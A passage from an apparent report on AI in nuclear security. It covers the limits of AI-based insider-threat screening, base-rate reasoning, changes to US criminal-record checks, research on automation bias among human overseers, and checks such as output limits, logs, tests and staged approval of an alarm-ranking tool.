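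## Judging whether staff can be trusted

The people who weigh the uranium, check the seals and review the camera footage could also steal the uranium. Fences and guards do little to stop them, because insiders already have a badge and a reason to be in the building. Plants rely on vetting and monitoring staff instead, and when an automated system makes a mistake in that work, an employee may lose their job.

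### The sabotage of Doel-4

On 5 August 2014, someone at Belgium's Doel-4 reactor manually opened a valve meant to drain the steam turbine's lubricating oil into an emergency reservoir in case of fire. There was no fire, and nobody had ordered the valve opened. About 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The turbine seized and the reactor shut down automatically. It restarted on 19 December, according to *Doel 4*, a statement by the plant's operator, Electrabel.

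The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that investigators concluded an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area had sabotaged the plant. They also found locks filled with glue and pumps that someone had shut down. There was no camera near the valve involved, and the badge system was poor. After seven years, the investigating magistrate closed the case without charging anyone.

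Nobody knows who sabotaged Doel-4, so nobody can say what software designed to identify dangerous employees in advance would have had to detect. A camera beside the valve might have shown who opened it, and a second person in the room might have prevented the sabotage, without anyone having to judge an employee's character.

### Four kinds of system

In their September 2025 study of AI and insider threats, Baweja and colleagues describe four kinds of system that judge people, all meant to inform a human decision.

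| System | What goes in | What comes out | What a person must do before it affects anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and document checks | Photographs, identity papers, employment and education records | A match score, or a flag on a document that may be forged | Trained staff review the result and decide whether the identity or document is genuine |
| Trustworthiness assessment | Criminal, financial and employment records | An overall risk score, or a list of specific concerns | An official with defined authority weighs the concerns in context and documents the decision |
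| Behaviour monitoring | Camera footage, door records, network activity | An alert that someone has departed from a normal pattern | Several reviewers look at what triggered the alert and investigate |
| Impairment detection | Facial expressions, eye movements, breathing, heart rate, speech | An alert for possible fatigue, alcohol or drugs | Staff confirm it by another method, and a medical professional considers other explanations |

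Identity and document checks are the most mature of the four, and employers can already buy several commercial products for them. The software may use face recognition, as an entry gate does, but staff have much more time to examine a doubtful match during a background check than at a gate.

Behaviour monitoring needs a definition of normal behaviour. If a technician at the fuel plant starts visiting the vault at three in the morning, software can detect the change from the door records, but it can't tell whether the technician is planning a theft or covering for a sick colleague. Baweja and colleagues point out that these systems detect only what sensors can observe, while a supervisor may know the person and the circumstances.

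Impairment is more urgent because the person may be about to start a shift. Both errors are dangerous, because a missed case could leave an exhausted operator at the controls and a false alert could remove someone the plant needs.

A proposed US rule for microreactors would allow equipment at an entrance to screen people passively for drugs or alcohol, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A positive result would generally lead to a proper test and would not be grounds for punishment by itself. The NRC's main security proposal would let professionals assess some workers' fitness by video. Someone would still have to be physically present in for-cause cases, partly because a professional can't smell alcohol over video.

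### The limit on prediction

Baweja and colleagues set one firm limit for every application: AI "should not be used for prediction of insider threat". They argue that insider attacks are too rare and the data too sparse for accurate predictions, and that false accusations do too much damage.

Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of something after new evidence, shows how much the rarity matters. Let b be the share of staff who are malicious insiders, s the chance that the software flags an insider (its sensitivity), and f the chance that it flags an innocent person. Then:

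P(insider | flag) = sb ÷ (sb + f(1 − b))

Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, one of whom is a malicious insider. The software has 99% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, which would be extraordinarily good. It will probably flag the insider, but it will also flag about 100 of the 9,999 innocent people:

(0.99 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

A flagged person therefore has about a 1% chance of being the insider, even though the software classifies 99% of the staff correctly.

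This rules out acting on the score. If the company suspended everyone the software flagged, it would send home about 100 innocent people to stop one insider, and it might run short of guards or reactor operators. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

No one could demonstrate even the 99% sensitivity. To show it with 95% confidence, a developer would need the software to flag 299 known insiders in a row. Baweja and colleagues note that very few incidents are known, so evaluators have to use substitute measures that may not reflect real performance.

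### Using a score to order reviews

A flag does carry some information, because by the same calculation it raises the probability that a person is an insider from one in 10,000 to about one in 100. An investigator who read the roughly 100 flagged files would have a 99% chance of seeing the insider's, compared with 1% for 100 files picked at random. If more realistic software caught half of all insiders and flagged 5% of innocent people, the 500 or so flagged files would still be ten times as likely to include the insider's as 500 picked at random. The investigator would also have to recognise the insider from the file.

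A plant could use this information to decide whose file to read first. If it reviews all 10,000 people every five years, it must read 2,000 files a year. A bad ranking would delay some reviews but wouldn't cancel any. The risk is much greater if the plant uses the score to decide who gets a review at all, because an insider with a good score would then get less scrutiny than before.

US nuclear power plants already use a psychological test that can lead to human review but can't replace it for the most critical jobs. *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, in the Code of Federal Regulations as it stood in July 2026, requires applicants for unescorted access to take a standardised test. A psychologist or psychiatrist sets the thresholds in advance, and a worrying score leads to a clinical interview. Applicants for the most critical jobs have an interview whatever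 they score.

An overall AI risk score is harder to reconcile with the limit on prediction. A score for how likely someone is to be "of concern" is very close to a prediction of insider threat, whatever the supplier calls it. Baweja and colleagues include such scores among their applications and see some promise in lenders' use of machine learning to assess credit, but they also say that performance may be an insurmountable obstacle. Plant operators who take the limit seriously should probably avoid overall scores and ask for a list of specific concerns instead.

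### Why facts are easier to check than character

A specific concern might be that a university has no record of the degree an applicant claims, which someone can settle by telephoning the university. To test the software, the plant could mix deliberate forgeries into 1,000 old files that staff have already verified, then count how many forgeries the software catches. The plant could easily create the 299 test cases that nobody has for insiders.

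Forgeries are also probably more common than saboteurs. If one application in 100 contained a forged certificate and the software had the same 99% sensitivity and 1% false positive rate, half the documents it flagged would be forged. Staff could check each flagged document before the applicant lost anything.

To test a trustworthiness score, the plant would need to know which employees later proved untrustworthy. It might wait decades for a single case of theft or sabotage. If it dismissed everyone with a bad score, it would never learn what those people would have done.

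Developers could instead train the software on past decisions by security officials. They could then measure how often it agreed with the officials, but not how often the officials were right. Baweja and colleagues describe overall trustworthiness as a fundamentally subjective judgement, which leaves plenty of room for bias.

The NRC's proposed rule for facilities like the imagined fuel plant would require a background investigation to cover at least identity, criminal history, employment, education, and character and reputation. The first four are matters of fact that software could help to verify. Assessing character and reputation requires a judgement, which a person should make.

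When a background check finds a fact about an applicant, staff still have to decide what it means. An old conviction for a fight may matter less than a recent one for fraud, but it may matter more if the applicant wants to carry a gun. Software can also attach a correct record to the wrong person, especially if it matches people by name, so staff need to confirm that the record belongs to the applicant before they decide how much it matters.

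### People also make mistakes

The best objection to limiting AI in this way is that the existing human system also fails. Doel's saboteur had legitimate access. Two Belgian nuclear employees left to fight for Islamic State in Syria in 2012, according to TheBlaze's *Two Employees at Belgian Nuclear Plant Fled to Syria* (2016), which relied on a New York Times report. One reportedly died there, and a Belgian court convicted the other of terrorism-related offences in 2014. They left two years before the sabotage and probably had nothing to do with it, but their cases show that people with access can become dangerous after they are hired, which a check at hiring can't detect.

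Bayes's rule applies to human suspicion too. If supervisors reported 1% of their innocent staff as possible insiders, nearly all of their reports would be wrong, as with the software. Somebody should investigate a report from either source before the plant makes a lasting decision.

Staff at US reactors must report colleagues' worrying behaviour, and each report goes to a reviewing official, who reassesses the person's access. If the official has reason to think the person untrustworthy, they must withdraw or terminate that access while they investigate. A plant that treated every AI alert as sufficient reason could suspend 100 innocent people without breaking this procedure. Plants should state in advance that an alert starts an inquiry but does not by itself justify withdrawing access.

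Software's advantages over people are that it can watch continuously, apply the same criteria to everyone, and connect small signs spread across several departments. Baweja and colleagues consider these advantages valuable. The base-rate calculation limits only what a plant can conclude from an alert, so it doesn't contradict them.

### Automated criminal-record notices

Continuous checking works best when it looks for a specific fact, such as a criminal record. A US plant sends a worker's fingerprints through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to the Federal Bureau of Investigation, which compares them with its records. The NRC's *Licensee Criminal History Records Checks & Firearms Background Check Information* explains that the plant receives any criminal history and decides whether to grant access. The plant must repeat the check every five years, or every three for critical staff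 such as armed officers, reactor operators and network administrators. Workers must report their own arrests between checks.

The FBI's Rap Back service automatically reports new criminal activity by people who have already had a fingerprint check. It makes no prediction and needs no AI. The NRC's proposed security rule would relax several requirements for plants that join this service, or a similar government programme, through an agreement with the commission. The final rule was due on 12 January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026, last updated 1 September).

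| Requirement | Rule in force | Proposal, plant not enrolled | Proposal, plant enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal history update, most staff | Every 5 years | Every 5 years | Every 10 years |
| Criminal history update, critical staff | Every 3 years | Every 5 years | Every 10 years |
| Repeat credit check | Every 5 years, or 3 for critical staff | None | None |
| Renewed approval of the list of people allowed into vital areas | Every 31 days | Every 31 days | Every 6 months |

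For criminal records, the exchange looks reasonable. Suppose a guard is arrested at a random time and doesn't report it. With a check every three years, the plant will find out after 18 months on average. An automated notice could arrive much sooner. If the service missed the arrest, though, the plant would wait an average of five years for the next ten-year check. If the service missed a share m of arrests, and its other notices came almost immediately, the average wait would be:

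5m years

If the service missed 10% of arrests, the average wait would be six months. Waits would be shorter than with the three-year check as long as the service missed fewer than 30%.

The periodic check might not catch the missed arrests either, because both methods rely on FBI records and would miss any arrest that the police never reported to the FBI. The longer interval matters more if a clerical error has left an employee out of the service. The plant could guard against this by using simple software to compare its list of enrolled staff with its list of active badges every month.

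An automated notice would also expose anyone who had hidden an arrest. Under the current rule, failing to report one is sufficient cause for losing access. But an arrest is not a conviction, so someone still has to find out what happened. When a worker reports an arrest, the official must reconsider their access the same day. A plant could sensibly apply the same deadline to automated notices.

The case for renewing the vital-area list less often is much weaker. Managers renew it to confirm that each person still needs to enter those areas for work, and a criminal-record service doesn't show whether someone has changed jobs. An employee who moved to another department the day after an approval could stay on the list for six months instead of one. A plant could avoid this by linking the list to its personnel records, so that a change of job automatically prompted a manager to review access.

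The proposal would also drop the annual supervisory review for workers whose supervisors see them often enough to form a reasonable opinion, because the NRC considers it redundant in those cases. The NRC also sees little value in repeat credit checks, and expects criminal history updates and behavioural observation to reveal problems more effectively. That may be right, but debt is a familiar motive for theft, and someone can get into serious debt without being arrested. The plant would then depend more on colleagues noticing and reporting problems.

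### Privacy, bias and appeal

These systems collect information that people would normally keep from their employer. US reactor operators need a worker's signed consent before they start a background investigation, but they can deny access to anyone who refuses. Since a worker can refuse only by giving up the job, limits on how the data is used matter more than the signature.

Baweja and colleagues recommend collecting only data relevant to security, keeping health data separate from personnel records, and keeping nuclear material accounting data out of systems that evaluate staff. They also warn that AI models can reproduce parts of their training data, so a model trained on personnel files might reveal someone's debts or convictions to another user.

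The database of vetting information would help a thief find a colleague to bribe or threaten. US rules already require plants to establish that the people who manage such databases are trustworthy. An AI supplier's engineers would presumably need the same checks if they could read the files.

Bias can enter through the records or the definition of normal behaviour. Some groups may have more police records because officers stopped them more often, and recent immigrants may have fewer records of any kind. Baweja and colleagues warn that monitoring systems may flag cultural differences or neurodivergent behaviour, and that impairment detectors may react to disabilities and medical conditions.

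Repeated monitoring makes false alarms a bigger problem. If the software checked all 10,000 staff every month and wrongly flagged 100 of them at random each time, it would flag about 1,100 innocent people at least once in a year. But the errors would probably persist, because a habit that looks odd in January will still look odd in February. The same 100 people might then face questions every month, and their colleagues might start to believe the suspicion was justified.

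A plant can test for part of this problem by comparing false positive rates between groups, but this is difficult when the groups are small. In a group of 50 people, a 1% rate would produce an average of 0.5 false flags per check and a 3% rate would produce 1.5, so a single check would provide little evidence of which rate applies. The plant also cannot test whether the software catches insiders from different groups equally well, because it has no insiders to test the software on.

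Workers also need a way to challenge a decision, since its effects can extend well beyond one plant. If one US reactor operator denies someone access, any other must complete a full new vetting process before letting that person into its protected area, even with an escort. Under the current rule, workers can correct inaccurate information in the investigation. Those who lose access must be told why, and they can submit more information and ask for an impartial internal review. They remain without access during the review.

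A worker can answer a specific allegation, for example by showing that an arrest record belongs to someone with the same name. If a plant denied access because of a risk score of 83 out of 100, the worker could not challenge the score in the same way unless the plant could say which facts had produced it. Without those facts, the reviewers would have nothing to examine.

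## How well people oversee automated systems

An alarm station operator, an officer at an entry gate and an official who reviews flagged personnel files are all supposed to catch software's mistakes. They can also add mistakes of their own. Suppose a system is wrong in a share w of cases, and the person overseeing it corrects a share c of the wrong outputs but overturns a share d of the right ones. Human oversight then reduces the number of mistakes only if:

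wc > (1 − w)d

Suppose an alarm filter is wrong 5% of the time and an operator approves or rejects each decision. If the operator corrects 60% of the wrong decisions and overturns 2% of the right ones, then in 1,000 cases they fix 30 mistakes and add 19. If the filter is wrong only 1% of the time, an operator working at the same rates fixes six and adds about 20.

That count treats all mistakes as equal, but a plant might accept 20 unnecessary guard trips to catch one intruder. The operator still has to catch the intruder, and psychologists have found several reasons why people in this position fail to.

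### Attention over a long watch

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simple simulation of their job. Participants watched a pointer move in steps around a blank dial for two hours and responded whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

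European rules require airport security officers to stop screening X-ray images after 20 minutes. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, think the limit comes from experiments like Mackworth's rather than from research on X-ray screening, so they tested it at a working airport. For four months, 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time while 19 others kept to about 20. The airport's software adds fictional weapons to some images of real bags, so the researchers could measure how many each screener found.

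The share of threats that screeners found held steady over time when the workload was low or average. It fell in long sessions only when images came quickly, because the screeners then sped up. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez with a similar result. In that study, screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute found 94% of the fictional threats at first and 87% after half an hour.

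The screeners in the four-month study could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the longest ones probably came from people who still felt alert. They also made a decision every few seconds. An operator who approves a steady stream of alarm decisions does similar work, but an officer who watches an automatic gate admit the right people for hours is much more like Mackworth's participants. Fading attention is therefore a bigger problem for supervision than for approval. It hardly affects an accountant checking an anomaly alert, because the accountant can take a break at any time.

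### Rare targets

Laboratory studies of visual search often put a target in about half the pictures. When researchers make targets rare, people miss a much larger share of them, and in some experiments the miss rate rises from 10% to 30% or 40% with nothing else changed. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other objects. Instead, people needed much more evidence before reporting a target, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations.

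A sharper camera may therefore not help much, because the operator can see the intruder well enough but is too ready to decide it's nothing. Experience doesn't seem to protect people either, since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn, which is one argument for giving operators extra practice through unannounced tests.

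The size of the effect for guards is hard to estimate. In many of the experiments, participants learned after every picture whether they were right, which made the bias larger, but guards seldom get this feedback. Smaller studies also tended to report bigger effects, so the average may be too high. But the bias grew as targets became rarer. Few experiments have used less than one target per 100 pictures, and real intrusions at a fence are far rarer than that.

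Studies that use pictures of letters or luggage do not test nuclear material accountants, but accountants face the same temptation to assume that nothing is wrong. Nearly every discrepancy they have seen turned out to be an error in the figures, and staff at the THORP reprocessing plant assumed that a 3% difference was one too.

### Accepting wrong outputs

Automation bias is easiest to measure when researchers control when the machine is wrong. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to look for a perfect T among ten letters, where the others had off-centre crossbars. Without help, 37 people found about 74% of the Ts. Another 208 people saw a blue box around the letter supposedly chosen by a machine-learning model. The researchers placed the boxes themselves, so that the supposed model was right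 between 50% and 95% of the time.

People were almost always right when the model was right. When it missed a T, people using it were less likely to find the letter than people with no help. They usually noticed when the model drew a box around the wrong letter, because they only had to look inside the box. But they caught significantly fewer of these errors when the model was right 95% of the time than when it was right 50%. Each person saw only two such boxes in the 95% condition, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

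Among people who worked with the 50% model, those who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the trials where it was wrong, compared with 85% for those who judged its accuracy correctly. Careless participants may have done badly both at estimating the model's accuracy and at answering the questions, but a plant should still be wary of giving its operators a supplier's most flattering accuracy figure.

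Professionals are harder to mislead. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 airport screeners and analysed the results of 99. The screeners had 15 seconds per image to look for bombs, guns and knives. Software drew a red frame around possible explosives. It marked 75% of the bombs and raised false alarms on about 7% of the images without a bomb.

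The screeners recognised most of the wrong frames. They found between 90% and 93% of the bombs, including many that the software had missed. But a frame around something harmless could distract them from a knife elsewhere in the bag, and the share of knives found was about eight percentage points lower among screeners who saw such frames. In the group where every wrong frame was on a bag with a gun or a knife, only half the knife images had a wrong frame. If those images caused the whole drop, detection on them fell by closer to 16 points.

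The software was not designed to detect knives. A similar problem could occur at a fence if a box labelled "deer" drew the operator's attention away from a person at the edge of the picture. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an explosives alarm for a second search, without leaving that decision to the screener, who should still inspect the image for everything else.

The difference between the online volunteers and the screeners fits a wider pattern. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't used specialists doing tasks that suited their expertise. Three of the nine also used specialists on realistic tasks, and the bias they found was much weaker. Trained guards and accountants would therefore probably do better than the online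 volunteers. They might do worse than the airport screeners, though, because the screeners saw 32 wrong alarms in a single session and had good reason to stay suspicious, while a guard might see one wrong dismissal in a year.

### Skills that fade

The best direct evidence on lost skills comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced an AI detection aid. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

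Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. The 13 doctors in the study performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
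|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in their performance from the first phase to the last, so these doctors neither lost skill nor kept the gain.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian trial's results are statistically compatible with a fall among experienced doctors from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. It is reasonable to suspect some loss of skill, but not to assume a particular amount.

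Guards could lose more skill than the doctors did, because the doctors still carried out every examination themselves, with AI pointing things out. A filter that cut an alarm operator's nuisance alarms from 67 a shift to three would remove most of the operator's practice at assessing alarms. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* warns that AI could erode the skills of regulators and researchers as well as plant operators. That would be a problem for a regulator, which needs staff who can tell when a plant operator's oversight has stopped working.

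### Distrust, complacency and handing over control

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe two opposite ways oversight can fail. People may distrust an AI system and second-guess everything it does, or they may assume it is always right, stop checking it, and so no longer be an effective backup. By contrast, the regulators say, operators trust the instruments in a reactor control room because they are reliable and predictable, and because a faulty one is usually easy to spot. Operators can even memorise the logic circuits, which nobody can do with a neural network.

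Distrust gets less attention than complacency but may be just as common. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task with AI advice. People switched to a wrong AI answer 9.0% of the time in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice is a problem with d in the formula at the start of this section, and it does more harm as the AI improves because there are more correct answers to overturn.

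The regulators want designers to work out how much the person must know about the system, how they monitor it and how it monitors itself. Designers also need to decide who or what recognises that the person should step in, how control passes to the person, and when it can return to the system.

Suppose rain blurs the cameras at the fuel plant and the alarm filter stops suppressing alarms, as it should. The operator's screen, almost empty all night, now shows twenty alarms. The operator needs to know at once that the filter has stopped, in which zones, and what it dismissed in the previous few minutes, since one of those alarms may have been the start of an intrusion. The plant also needs a rule for switching the filter back on. Half an hour of clear pictures would be a sensible minimum, because otherwise control could pass back and forth between the filter and the operator with every shower.

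Training has to cover both how to take control from the AI and how to restore it afterwards, as the regulators suggest. They also ask whether to keep a minimum level of qualification for staff whose jobs AI assists. If a plant hires less skilled operators because the filter handles most of the task, those operators will be in charge when the filter stops working.

### When two do worse than one

Adding a person to a machine can produce worse results than leaving either one alone, even if nobody is tired or complacent. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares the decisions of security inspectors and a detection model on 33,819 images. An expert reviewed both and judged that 8,627 of the images should have led to a rejection. The last two rows of this table show what the same decisions would have produced under two simple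 rules for combining them:

| Who decides | Dangerous images cleared | Harmless images rejected | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors alone | 840 | 1,224 | 2,064 |
| Model alone | 339 | 4,952 | 5,291 |
| Reject only if both reject | 1,179 | 479 | 1,658 |
| Reject if either rejects | 0 | 5,697 | 5,697 |

In the third row, an inspector reviews only the images the model flags and can overrule it. This team makes the fewest total mistakes, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that. But it clears about three and a half times as many dangerous images as the model alone, because a threat gets through if the model misses it or the inspector wrongly overrules the flag.

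The zero in the last row is probably too low, since the expert may have missed some of the same items as everyone else. A quarter of the images should have been rejected, far more than at any real checkpoint, and inspectors would have made different choices if they had seen the model's result first. Even so, a person who can only dismiss a filter's alarms can't reduce the number of items it misses.

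*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Combinations tended to help where people alone were better than the AI alone, perhaps because those people also knew when to overrule it. This suggests that human approval is most useful in tasks where trained staff still outperform the software, which a plant can identify only by testing both.

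### Ten seconds to decide

Suppose the fuel plant's filter recommends closing an alarm and gives the operator ten seconds to accept or reject the recommendation. That is close to the time available in a storm, when an operator with three minutes to assess twenty alarms has nine seconds for each.

Huegli's screeners typically took about 3.4 seconds to respond to an image that contained a bomb, so ten seconds can be long enough to judge a picture. But in that time an operator can't telephone anyone or find out whether a roofer is working late. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias among people who examine tissue samples, notes that earlier findings conflict on whether time pressure makes the bias worse. The operator's main difficulty may be how little they can check in the time available, more than the hurry itself.

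A quick look at many alarms can still be better than a careful look at a few. Suppose one of the twenty alarms is real and the operator has three minutes. At 30 seconds each, they reach six alarms, and if they recognise a real intruder 90% of the time, their chance of catching this one is 27%. At ten seconds each, they reach 18, and even if they recognise only 60% of intruders at that speed, the chance doubles to 54%. On a quiet night, when the operator has three minutes for a single alarm, a ten-second limit has no such benefit and the plant should remove it.

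The operator also needs information that doesn't come from the filter, which means the recorded video from before and after the alarm, ideally shown before the recommendation appears. The form of the recommendation matters too. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people comparing faces leaned towards "match" when software gave them a yes-or-no verdict, and did worse on pairs that didn't match. A similarity score didn't have as strong an effect. An officer checking people at the fuel plant's gate would probably do better with a score than with a yes-or-no verdict.

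Authority means that the operator can reject a recommendation without needing permission or facing extra work or criticism. If accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a written explanation, the procedure favors accepting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels they believed an AI had suggested, and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. A manager who complains about every unnecessary guard trip would have much the same effect.

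Operators are competent for this job only if they can still assess an alarm without the filter, so they need regular practice at it. They also need a manageable number of cases. An operator who takes ten seconds per decision makes six a minute, slightly above the rate at which airport screeners began to miss more after 20 minutes. Operators might manage that pace during a short storm, but not for a whole shift.

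Finally, the system needs a default for when the ten seconds run out. If the alarm closes automatically, the filter has dismissed it without the operator's approval. If it stays open and a guard goes to look, a distracted operator may cause an unnecessary trip but not a missed intrusion. This setting probably matters more than the exact number of seconds, and an inspector can check it in a minute.

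### Who answers for the mistake

Critics argue that oversight rules can leave the overseer to take the blame when a system fails, even though they had little control over it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that people often can't do the checking such policies expect of them. He argues that the policies then make flawed systems look acceptable and shift blame from the organisations that chose the systems to front-line staff.

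The nuclear regulators haven't settled whether a person working with a machine decision-maker is responsible for its behaviour. In a joint paper, they write that the person "may or may not be responsible", and that this could affect how they license reactor operators.

Evidence also supports human oversight. Huegli's software could find only explosives, so people found all the guns and knives that were caught. People also cope with events that designers did not anticipate. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* points out that this is a large part of why nuclear safety specialists have long regarded workers as an essential safety system in their own right. Baweja and colleagues add that engaged oversight keeps people responsible for a site's security. They want operators to be able to explain, at every stage, any decision that affects someone's safety, security or livelihood.

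The critics are right about oversight that exists only on paper, but the defenders are right when people have the means to do the job. Responsibility should therefore rest with whoever had control. An operator who had a clear picture and enough time can fairly be held responsible for closing an alarm with a person in plain view. If the camera was broken, as at Y-12, or the alarm was one of twenty, the manager who accepted those conditions should be held responsible. Before switching a system on, plants could record who set the time limit and the number of alarms one operator has to handle.

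## Checks that keep human control in place

Recording who set a time limit helps establish who was responsible for a mistake, but a plant also needs ways to catch mistakes before they do harm. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC think most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance of safety. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the equipment and procedures around the AI.

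### Limits on outputs, and isolation

An output limit protects the plant when the AI does something nobody expected. Conventional software or wiring sits between the AI and the rest of the plant and passes on only permitted outputs. If the AI ranks alarms, the permitted output could be a list that contains every current alarm exactly once. A few lines of code can compare the AI's list with the list from the sensors, and show the operator the sensors' list if an alarm is missing. The operator then still sees every alarm, although the AI may rank them badly.

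A limit helps only if every output it allows is tolerable. A rule that lets a filter hide at most ten alarms an hour would stop it from silencing the whole site, but an intruder could have set off one of those ten.

Isolation stops a fault or an attack from spreading between systems. For example, a trial tool can receive a copy of the alarm data through a one-way link, which has no physical means of carrying signals back. Someone who took over the tool couldn't use that link to reach the alarm system. But the link doesn't protect the tool from false sensor data, and software updates still need another way in.

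### A second method

Some errors are consistent, so running the same system again won't reveal them. The three regulators apply the long-standing nuclear principle that safety should never depend on a single layer of defence, however robust. In their checklist for systems that detect impairment, Baweja and colleagues likewise call for confirmation by a different method, partly because someone might manipulate the system to harm a coworker.

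The second method must not be prone to the same failures as the first. Two copies of one model will usually miss the same intruder, and so will two models that use the same fogged camera. Radar is a better backup for a camera, and sending an officer to look is better still if there is time. The same problem can affect many sites at once, and the regulators warn of common-cause failure when several reactor sites install the same AI system.

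### Logs and unannounced tests

If a filter wrongly dismisses an alarm, investigators need a log to reconstruct the decision. It should include the signals and images the model received, the model's version, settings, and output, what appeared on the operator's screen, and what the operator did. The version matters because a retrained model may give a different answer to the same input. Even with a complete log, investigators won't be able to tell why a neural network reached its answer, but they will be able to tell whether the operator had a fair chance to notice the mistake.

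Baweja and colleagues also want plants to record the reasons whenever staff go against a system's recommendation on someone's identity or documents. In an alarm station, that could discourage operators from rejecting bad advice, because accepting it would be less work. Asking for a one-click reason whether operators accept or reject the advice would avoid the problem.

Unannounced tests catch a decline that nobody has noticed. Baweja and colleagues recommend periodic tests with known outcomes, and for some systems they want tests in different lighting and at different times of day. If a filter that used to pass 98% of real alarms now passes only 80%, the chance that it will miss at least one of n test alarms is:

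1 − 0.8ⁿ

Fourteen tests give a 96% chance of at least one miss. At two tests a week, the plant would probably discover the decline within seven weeks. But a filter that still passes 98% also has a 25% chance of missing at least one of the 14, so a single miss should lead to more tests before anyone draws a conclusion.

Replaying a recording tests the filter and the operator, while sending someone to the fence tests the sensors too. A plant probably needs both, because it can replay recordings every week but can't practically stage crossings that often.

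### Manual methods that staff still use

A written procedure for manual operation is little help if nobody has used it for two years. Baweja and colleagues recommend keeping traditional monitoring alongside automated systems that observe behaviour, and holding regular exercises so that people can still do the work manually.

For alarm assessment, a plant could switch the filter off for one shift a month for each operator. At the 200-sensor site described earlier, the operator would assess about 67 alarms during that shift. If the plant included some test alarms, it would also learn how well its operators perform without the filter, which it needs to know to judge whether the filter helps.

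### Fresh approval after a change

AI systems can get worse even when nobody changes them. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe data drift, in which the data a system receives stop resembling its training data, and model drift, in which the model no longer represents what it is supposed to. New lights along a fence could cause data drift. Retraining may restore performance, but it can also introduce new errors.

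A retrained model should go through the same tests as its predecessor, with separate results for each type of intruder and weather, because a better average could hide a worse result for intruders who crawl. A model that keeps learning while in use has no fixed version to approve, so the simplest solution is to freeze it and update it in scheduled batches.

A new use also needs approval, even if the software stays the same. The regulators give the example of a camera system that watches for fire in an auxiliary building. An operator might want to reuse it in a room full of safety equipment, but the lighting, the background and the consequences of a missed fire would differ.

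### An alarm-ranking tool in three steps

Suppose the fuel plant buys a tool to rank alarms and hopes eventually to let it suppress them. The checks from the regulators and from Baweja and colleagues suggest a sequence for making that change, though neither source sets one out.

| Step | What the tool does | Evidence needed first | Who should approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Ranks a copy of the alarms, which operators don't see | The tool can't affect live alarms, and the plant knows where the model and its training data came from | Security manager and computer security team |
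| Advice | Reorders the operator's list but leaves every alarm on it | The tool ranks staged intrusions near the top, including in storms | The same two and the alarm station supervisor, plus the regulator if the security plan changes |
| Suppression | Hides alarms it classifies as harmless | The tool passes nearly all test alarms, operators detect more intrusions with its help, and it stops suppressing when equipment fails | The executive responsible for security, then the regulator |

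The trial should last about a year, to cover every season. Scoring the tool only by comparing its rankings with the causes that operators record would count the operators' mistakes as correct answers. At Y-12, for example, the guards took hammering on a wall for maintenance work, and a tool that agreed with them would have scored well. Staged crossings are a more reliable test because their cause is known. When the tool and an operator disagree about an ordinary alarm, someone who hasn't seen either answer should review the recording.

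Before the advice step, the plant has to decide how high the tool must rank a real intrusion. An operator with three minutes and twenty alarms can check six, so the intrusion needs to be in the top six. Showing with 95% confidence that the tool does this at least 95% of the time would require it to succeed in 59 staged storms in a row. Engineers could build most of these by adding a recorded test crossing to the alarms from a real storm.

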